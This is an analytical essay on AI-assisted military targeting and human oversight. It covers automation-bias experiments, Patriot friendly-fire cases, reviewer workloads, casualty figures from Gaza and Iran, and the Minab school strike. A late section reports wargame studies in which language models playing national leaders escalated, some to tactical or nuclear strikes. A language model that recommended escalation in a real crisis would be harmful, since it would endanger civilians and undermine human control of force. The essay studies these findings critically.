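On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radar missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, received no reply and launched a missile. Both men on board the Tornado died instantly.

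The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had covered generic threats instead of false alarms. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked one of the identification codes that all coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The inquiry concluded that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft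 as its flight path changed.

According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement when it killed allies by shooting down a Tornado jet.

On 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, and its pilot, Lt. Nathan White, died. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (NBC News) reports that this time investigators found soldiers had violated launch procedures, but that the public summary did not explain how, or why the batteries misidentified the jet. Central Command took more than 20 months to release the summary (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The Tornado case is therefore much better evidence of how supervision failed.

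The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. The system probably hit all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Its operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited a heavy missile attack. But there were some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, compared with those nine missiles. If the software had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones.

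The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already decided for themselves whether to fire, so an extra approval step would have helped them little without more time or better information.

Supervisors can also fail to use their power to intervene. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea. The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to the investigation described in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

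### How often people follow wrong advice

The Patriot inquiries explain individual failures. Researchers measure how common automation bias is by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept it.

The largest such study with a military theme, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. However, the sample contained few experts, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual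 questions about AI correctly.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the original test who had also attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

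People do far worse when they cannot check a machine's recommendation. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 participants a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot adviser agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, little better than chance. The task was not meant to resemble real target identification, but the pattern fits research summarised in the medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which found that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

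Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

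The effect of time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7 per cent. A time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Tiredness may matter too. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that fatigue made people more confident in their false alarms during a simulated search for undersea threats.

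### Explanations and language models

Explanations can make software's wrong answers more persuasive, even though they are an obvious way to help people check its recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians answers from a language model, with links to medical sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 of their own mistakes but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

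Physicians accepted the model's wrong answers far more often when its sources seemed to support those answers. In cases where the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 23 of 25 times when no source seemed to support the model, and 8 of 23 times when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the model, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to spot.

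Other experiments give mixed results on whether explanations help people judge a machine's advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. They made no clear difference to how often people overrode wrong advice, which was about 40 per cent with or without them. In a trial with 457 participants, described in *From model failure to system harm*, image-based explanations did not significantly protect clinicians from biased AI. However, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations increased the rate of recovery from wrong answers on US law school admission test questions, from 27.5 to 47.5 per cent.

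The type of task may explain the difference. A reader can check a logical argument step by step and find the flaws in a bad explanation from the text alone. To check an explanation that identifies a truck as a launcher by its length and wheels, an officer still has to look at the truck.

Software might also influence judgements about how many civilian deaths to accept. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. About half changed their answer when the adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again. The study had no group without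 advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked them again.

### Trusting the machine too little

People also reject good advice. In Chanda's study, physicians kept their own wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the language model was right. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues, which found that people preferred human forecasters even after watching an algorithm do better.

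Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that distrust was much more common than overtrust. Their figures probably exaggerate distrust. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their count of 516 for cadets is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice. That total would be about 524, since 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who already agreed with correct advice and had nothing to change.

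Distrusting a machine can be as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Officers could make the same mistake with software that warns of civilians near a target if they have learned to ignore its alerts.

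### From cadets and doctors to officers

Trained officers would probably do better than the civilians in these experiments. In the practice rounds of the aircraft task, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, so the civilians had good reason to take advice. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which suggests that something else about the cadets also helped. It may have been their military training, as the researchers suspect, but the experiment did not test this, and the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets.

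Reviewing real targets is harder than the experiment in other ways. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to doubt it. Targeting software that is right nine times in ten would give reviewers far less practice at catching its mistakes, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate. The cadets judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes. They did not work a night shift, face a commander who wanted more targets or fear for their own lives, as the Patriot crew did.

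Cadets also have little experience, and the radiologists' results show that long experience reduces overtrust without removing it. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) found US service members sceptical about teaming with machines, and *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studied what shapes trust in AI among officers at two American war colleges. These surveys of serving personnel do not show how well they check a machine's recommendation, because people who say they distrust software may still accept its answers when they are busy.

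The general problem therefore very probably applies to officers, but the percentages do not. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. No military appears to have published a test of how many wrong targets its reviewers catch.

### A thousand targets in a day

If software proposes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and each needs a 30-minute review, the reviews will take 500 hours of work, which requires about 21 reviewers on duty at all times. With eight-hour shifts, the headquarters needs 63 people, before allowing for breaks or illness. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each junior suspect in Gaza. At that rate, one person could review all 1,000 targets in under six hours.

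A headquarters with five reviewers on duty around the clock has 120 hours of reviewing time a day. If it receives 1,000 targets a day, that allows about seven minutes per target. At 30 minutes each, the reviewers can examine only 240 targets, and the other 760 have to wait.

Now suppose that 10 per cent of the proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch half of those. A formula from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a study of how institutions check AI output, gives the number that pass:

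*V* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

If a headquarters reviews 1,000 targets a day, 10% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, then 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 50 wrong targets pass every day. The headquarters sees only the 50 errors that its reviewers caught, and could take them as proof that the review works.

Rejecting more targets does not necessarily make the final list more accurate. Suppose a machine proposes 900 correct targets, along with some wrong ones, and reviewers miss 50 of the wrong ones. If they approve all the correct targets, the final list has 950 entries and about 5 per cent are wrong. If they reject a third of the correct targets, the same 50 mistakes remain on a list of 650, so nearly 8 per cent are wrong. If commanders then asked for more proposals to replace the rejected targets, more mistakes would get through.

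### Ways to strengthen review

A second reviewer who also catches half of the mistakes would cut the remaining 50 to 25. This would take another 475 hours a day, or about 20 more people on duty. The second review works that well only if the two reviewers miss different things. If 40 of the 50 mistakes can't be seen on the screen both reviewers use, the second reviewer would catch five of the other ten, and 45 would still pass. The second reviewer should therefore have different evidence, such as recent video instead of phone records, and should not see the first reviewer's answer.

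*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that reviewers make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Several of the experiments already included this safeguard. Chanda's physicians, for example, wrote down their own answers first but still abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong. Recording the first answer still lets a supervisor check who changed their mind.

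A headquarters could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by secretly adding known mistakes to the list, counting how many are approved, and removing them before anyone plans a strike. With 20 test cases a day, a reviewer who catches ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. After ten days and 200 cases, the range narrows to about 43 to 57 per cent if the reviewer still catches half. The tests also have to resemble real mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of the time that AI saves, warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. It also cites research on visual search, which found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reviewer may therefore do well in a week full of test cases and worse once the tests stop.

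*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises research finding that designs that force users to deliberate can reduce overreliance, though users like them less. *PaperTrail* (2026) adds that some of these measures, such as withholding a direct answer, slow users down without reliably helping them tell good advice from bad. A delay is most useful when new evidence is about to arrive, as it was for the Tornado. Making an officer look at the same red frame for another minute would achieve little, and the launcher might escape.

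Software can help reviewers use their time better by showing them where to look. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a tool that pointed people to the relevant passages in court files raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and saved time. A targeting program could likewise open the original image and show its date, instead of giving a verdict. But making checking easier does not always make it more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), people who used a clearer display to review the work of AI agents found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate.

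Logs cannot stop a bad strike, but supervisors can use them to find reviewers who habitually approve targets without checking the evidence. If the system records how long each reviewer spent and which sources they opened, a supervisor can see, for example, that someone approved 200 targets without opening any video. Reviewers should give reasons for approving as well as refusing, and someone should recheck a sample of approvals. Commanders must also find out what the strikes hit, because the logs show only whether staff followed the procedure.

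The Patriot inquiry most directly supports training as a remedy, since the crew had not practised recognising false alarms. General warnings are unlikely to be enough. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, encouraging people to distrust wrong advice did not improve their performance. Telling reviewers that a system is reliable can also mislead them. Kahn's cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, although its advice was no more accurate. Better training would use the software's past mistakes, such as a timber lorry labelled as a launcher, so that officers learn to recognise similar errors.

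## Arguments and evidence for and against faster decisions

Checking a target properly takes time, and people can die because of the delay. A missile launcher may fire at a city while an officer is still reviewing video of it. Hasty decisions can also kill people, as happened on 28 February 2026, when American missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. An hour's delay matters far more for some decisions than for others, and people who argue about speed in general terms tend to overlook this.

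### Launchers and incoming fire

The case for speed is clearest with mobile missile launchers, because one that gets away can fire again the next day. Within days of the start of the June 2025 war, Israel's military said it had put about half of Iran's launchers out of action, and Iran's salvos shrank after the first nights. Speed was only one cause of that decline, since Israeli bombs had also blocked entrances to underground missile bases and Iran may have been saving missiles.

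People under attack have even less time. A ballistic missile takes roughly 12 minutes to fly from Iran to Israel, and waiting for more information is unlikely to make it harmless.

Faster decisions help only if someone has detected the threat. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. They had sheltered in bunkers since 7 a.m., and a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9.38. Some 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof of their command post, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Radar had not picked it up and no alarm sounded, so software that chose interceptors in milliseconds would have had no target. Better radar or a stronger building might have saved the soldiers, some of whom had warned about their wooden-sided command post.

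### Getting ahead of the opponent

Supporters of automation also argue that the slower side loses. The idea goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot who completes the loop faster keeps changing the situation, so the opponent is always reacting to one that has already passed. In August 2020 an AI pilot won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The software received exact data on the other aircraft's position, which a real pilot rarely has.

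Arms companies apply the same reasoning to whole countries. According to Ynetnews, Palantir and Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, warn that the United States could lose if it restricts itself while China develops autonomous systems "100 times faster". The article gives no evidence for that figure, and the public evidence that China has removed people from decisions to attack is weak.

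A dogfight ends in minutes, but a long war gives the slower side time to catch up. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones and jammers, and neither has kept a technical lead for long. Falling behind in missile defence or in drones that resist jamming could still be disastrous, so the argument supports investing in these technologies, but it is a poor reason to hurry every step of an attack. If both sides halve the time their officers spend on each target, neither gains a speed advantage, and both will probably kill more people by mistake.

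### Better data and civilian deaths

According to Ynetnews, Israeli officials argue that AI reduces harm to civilians by making strikes more precise. This is plausible, because planners can wait until a house is empty if they know when the family leaves, and can use a smaller bomb if they know which room the target sleeps in.

But the number of deaths also depends on how often an air force strikes:

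civilian deaths = number of strikes × average civilian deaths per strike

Suppose better data cuts the average number of civilian deaths per strike from four to two, while faster planning raises the number of strikes from 100 to 300. Total civilian deaths then rise from 400 to 600. An official's claim that strikes had become more precise and a critic's claim that more civilians were dying would both be correct.

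Better data must also include information about civilians. A program that searches a street for launchers may not show an officer who lives there. Larry Lewis, who set up a centre on AI and autonomous systems at CNA, an American research institute, says militaries need tools built to reduce civilian casualties as well as tools that find targets faster. *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), the Iranian news agency ABNA's summary of a Newsweek article, reports his view.

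Sceptics say nobody has shown that AI reduces harm in practice. Craig Jones, a geographer at Newcastle University who studies military targeting, said there was "no evidence that AI lowers civilian deaths or wrongful targeting decisions" (Common Dreams, 2026). Shabibi (2026) reaches the same conclusion about Project Maven in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

Shabibi's main example is from October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people watching the video had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two farm labourers, and a third man, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

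The software correctly identified a vehicle, but it could not detect that the men inside were driving home from an olive press. The case shows how better detection can lead to a wrongful attack, though one raid cannot show whether Maven raised or lowered deaths overall. A rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven cannot show this either, because the fighting and the rules also changed over those years.

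### Casualty figures from Gaza and Iran

Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, had counted more than 70,000 deaths by late November 2025. Its count does not separate fighters from civilians, and Israeli officials long dismissed its figures. In January 2026 Israeli news outlets reported that the military accepted a figure of about 70,000, although an IDF spokesman said this was not official data.

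Independent researchers have found that Gaza's health ministry counted too few deaths. In a 2025 study in The Lancet, Jamaluddine and colleagues estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, when the ministry had counted 37,877. They based the estimate on the overlap between three lists of deaths, taken from hospital records, an online survey and obituaries on social media. The fewer names the lists share, the more deaths are probably missing from all three.

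The bigger dispute is over how many of the dead were civilians. In January 2025 the IDF said it had killed nearly 20,000 fighters. Gaza's health ministry then put total deaths at about 47,000, which would mean about 1.4 civilians died for every fighter. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May. The ministry's total in May was 53,000, which would mean about five civilians for every fighter. The IDF disputed the figures. The database would have missed fighters whom Israel could not name, so the true ratio may well lie between the two.

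Zamir's claim that new technology "dramatically reduced" civilian casualties is partly testable. In the first ten weeks of the ground invasion, from late October 2023, the ministry recorded roughly 1,500 deaths a week across Gaza. During the Gaza City offensive of September and October 2025, it recorded slightly more than 600 a week. These counts include fighters and some bodies that rescuers found later, but they suggest the weekly toll fell by more than half. They do not show that robots or AI caused the drop, because hundreds of thousands of people had left the city by then and the second operation was smaller.

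The figures for Iran are less detailed. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives a count of at least 1,255 reported deaths by mid-March 2026 but does not specify how many were civilians. Iran's education ministry reported damage to at least 66 schools. In September, Amnesty International (2026) called for an investigation into attacks in March that killed and injured dozens of civilians in crowded parts of Tehran.

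Israel reported hitting 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the Gaza war, by which time the health ministry had counted about 11,000 deaths. Ynet reported a similar number of targets in the first 15 days of the 2026 Iran war. That is about 0.7 deaths per target in Gaza and fewer than 0.1 in Iran. The Iranian count was incomplete, and the target total may include American strikes, but these problems are probably too small to explain the gap. Israel had AI-assisted targeting in both wars. In Gaza it bombed homes in one of the most crowded places in the world, while many of its targets in Iran were launchers, bases and factories.

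Some civilian deaths do not result from mistaken identity. Israel bombed Tehran's Evin prison in June 2025, killing 80 people, according to Sara Hossain, who chairs the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. Daily Maverick quotes her as saying there were reasonable grounds to call the attack a war crime. Evin is one of the best-known prisons in the Middle East, so Israel would hardly have needed better data to identify it.

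### Separating AI from the rules of engagement

When Israel expanded its use of AI in Gaza, it also changed how many civilian deaths it would accept. According to New York Times findings summarised by Common Dreams, commanders at first set a daily limit of 500 in addition to the limit of 20 per strike, but lifted the daily limit after a few days. Kingsley reported that from November 2023 the army tightened some of its rules again, and halved the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

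A hypothetical example shows how much a limit on expected civilian deaths per strike can matter. Software proposes 100 homes as targets, five at each expected death toll from one to 20. Under a limit of 20, officers may strike all 100 homes, with 1,050 expected civilian deaths. Under a limit of ten, they may strike 50, with 275 expected deaths. The lower limit reduces expected deaths by 74 per cent without any change to the software. If the army had updated the software in the same week, it could have wrongly attributed the reduction to the update.

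The real figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Gaza's health ministry recorded about 1,800 deaths a week up to the end of 2023 and about 450 a week in 2024. Over those months the army tightened its limits, began to save munitions and did more of its fighting on the ground. According to +972 Magazine's sources, it also stopped using Lavender to mass-produce targets for strikes on homes. Supporters of AI could therefore attribute the fall in deaths to better tools, while critics could attribute it to the army relying on them less.

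The software and the loose rules also make each other more harmful. Loose rules do little damage if analysts can find only ten targets a week, and a long list of targets does less damage if officers must refuse most of them. It therefore makes little sense to divide the deaths between the software and the rules.

The IDF's planning files could still help if they also record whether software or an analyst proposed each target and which limit applied. Researchers could then compare deaths from strikes on targets proposed by software with deaths from strikes on similar targets that analysts proposed in the same month under the same limit.

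### The school in Minab

If an armed force handles more targets with the same care, it will make more mistakes. If it also takes less care, mistakes grow faster than the number of targets. Suppose one target in ten is wrong. Reviewers who check 100 targets a day and catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones let two through. If they have to check 1,000 a day and catch only half of the wrong ones, they let 50 through, so ten times as many targets produce 25 times as many mistakes.

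The Minab strike is the best-documented case in which investigators have linked haste, bad data and AI. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds on the first morning of the war, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, calls it the American targeting error that has killed the most children this century.

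Iranian state media first reported five deaths, and officials had raised the number to 108 by that evening, according to Hengaw's *Dozens of schoolgirls killed in missile strike near IRGC base in Minab* (2026). Later Iranian figures ranged up to 175 or more. In April the local prosecutor gave a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reports at least 123 children killed.

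Early on, the journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that only the Iranian government had confirmed any deaths, and asked why reports mentioned 65 boys at a girls' school. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, so the school evidently taught both. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) also reported her accusation that Iran had used the children as shields. Putting a school beside a base endangers children, but it does not explain why missiles hit the school itself.

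At first neither attacker claimed the strike. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch that the military was "not aware" of any Israeli strikes in the area. Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that Israel and the United States had divided Iran between them, and that the American share included naval targets in the south. They were the first to report that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had reached that conclusion.

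President Donald Trump initially blamed Iran, and in July said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence against it is very strong. The United Nations mission, officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry and several news organisations all attribute the strike to American forces.

### What failed, and whether AI was to blame

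The building had once belonged to the base, but satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the two. An image from 2018 shows bright murals and a football pitch. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found dozens of photographs of the pupils online. Bloomberg reports that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later the database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and officers at US Central Command used the old data to draw up coordinates.

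Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry described several other failures to Bloomberg. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but much of that work now took minutes in Maven. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the school. These teams normally map the civilians around a target, though it is unclear whether a review would have exposed the mistake.

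The officials also said that some staff relied too heavily on AI. Those staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. The school was entered into Maven with the wrong label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

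Commentators have claimed more than this evidence supports. In May the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that faulty AI targeting had been identified as the cause of the school strike. A Ukrainian drone developer in Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, said the strike showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But a Tomahawk flies to coordinates that people give it, and no inquiry appears to have found that software mistook the school for a barracks or ordered the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

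The evidence suggests that AI contributed to the strike but did not introduce the mistake. People had failed for years to correct a database, software passed the error on, and staff trusted the result. This account depends on anonymous officials because the Pentagon had not published its report by late November. In October, Pentagon leaders intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

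The United Nations mission judged the strike more harshly, concluding that the school was the intended point of impact and finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding that American forces acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly. The mission therefore found that they aimed at the building without doing enough to learn what it was, not that they knew it was full of children. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

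Slower attacks have gone wrong in much the same way. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav military office and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved. In August 2021 Americans watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours, became more convinced that its driver was a terrorist, and then launched a drone strike that killed ten civilians. Extra time would have helped at Minab only if someone had used it to look at a recent image or search for the school's name.

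### Whether more targets win a war

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, despite some 13,000 American strikes in the opening weeks, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nine months into the war, and few tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* (Turse, 2026) had concluded in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. After Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, his son took over.

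Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but do not address whether hitting them will win the war. In July the head of Central Command told the Pentagon that the list of targets in Iran was largely exhausted, according to Axios sources cited by ABNA, but the war continued.

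Defenders of the software can fairly answer that nobody designed Maven to choose political aims, and that the objection applies mainly to the leaders who set them. The strikes destroyed real weapons, and a slower campaign with the same aims might have achieved even less. But a daily count of targets is easy to produce and can be mistaken for progress. American commanders in Vietnam made that mistake with body counts.

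### Fast systems in a crisis

A government that believes it is under attack may have only minutes to respond. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and ground radar later detected no missiles. An automatic response would have given him no time to question the warning.

An incident in 2026 suggests that AI can also create a false alarm. According to ABNA, CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence led the United States to believe a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The mistake came to light when American forces moved to make the ship accept an inspection. The serious claim that the episode nearly started a war rests on one unnamed source. Officials probably had time to check the intelligence, because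 a cargo ship usually spends days or weeks at sea.

When both sides use fast systems, each may react to the other before anyone in charge understands what is happening. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a war game in which people commanded forces with many autonomous systems during a crisis in East Asia. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Because this was a single game, it shows how such escalation might happen but can't be used to estimate how often it would.

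Since then, researchers have had language models play leaders or advisers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had each of five models play all the leaders of eight invented countries. Over 14 simulated days, the leaders chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated, often by building up arms, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic.

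Unlike that study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included human players. It gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same teams. The models made broadly similar choices to the experts but could be more aggressive. The simulated team members agreed with each other too readily, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

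In 2025 the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also tended to recommend tougher action when advising the United States or Britain than when advising Russia or China. An officer could therefore get different advice by changing the supplier or the name of the country. The models gave single answers to set questions, so the results do not show how a crisis would develop.

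Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with options from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in, although some reduced the violence. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but far more aggressive under a deadline.

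Twenty-one games between three models are a small sample, and a game with a winner may reward threats that a real leader would avoid. The models had no population to protect, and none was a system that an armed force uses. A model's behaviour also depends heavily on its instructions. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter reused the design of the 2024 study of invented countries with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make, and escalation fell substantially.

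The experiments give good reason not to let a language model choose a response in a crisis, and to test any model that advises on a response with the deadlines and instructions its users will give it. The experiments do not provide a usable estimate of the risk of war.

### Where minutes matter

The value of speed depends on what an attacker or defender loses by waiting and what they could learn in that time.

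| Decision | What waiting can cost | What waiting can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile aimed at a city | Lives, within seconds or minutes | Usually very little |
| Supporting soldiers under fire | Soldiers' lives, within minutes | Where friendly troops and civilians are |
| Striking a launcher that is about to leave | The launcher and the missiles it may fire later | Whether it is a decoy or a lorry, and who is nearby |
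| Striking a suspected militant at home | Perhaps the chance to find him that night | Whether he is the right man, and who else is inside |
| Bombing a fixed building | Often little, unless surprise matters | Whether its use has changed |
| Responding to suspicious intelligence in a crisis | Sometimes a great deal, often little | Whether the intelligence is wrong |

The launcher is the hardest case because people can die if the decision is delayed or rushed. Commanders can reduce this conflict by doing some of the work in advance, such as mapping the villages around likely launch sites, so that an officer needs to check only what has changed.

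A surprise attack makes strikes on fixed buildings seem urgent too, because planners want to hit many of them at once, before the enemy can move people or fire back. Surprise restricts the timing of the strikes, but staff can check most of the target list in the weeks before. They can also leave out a doubtful building without delaying the other strikes. At Minab, American forces hit at least six other buildings inside the compound that day, and they could have done so on schedule while someone rechecked the school.

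## Conditions set by the companies that supply the AI

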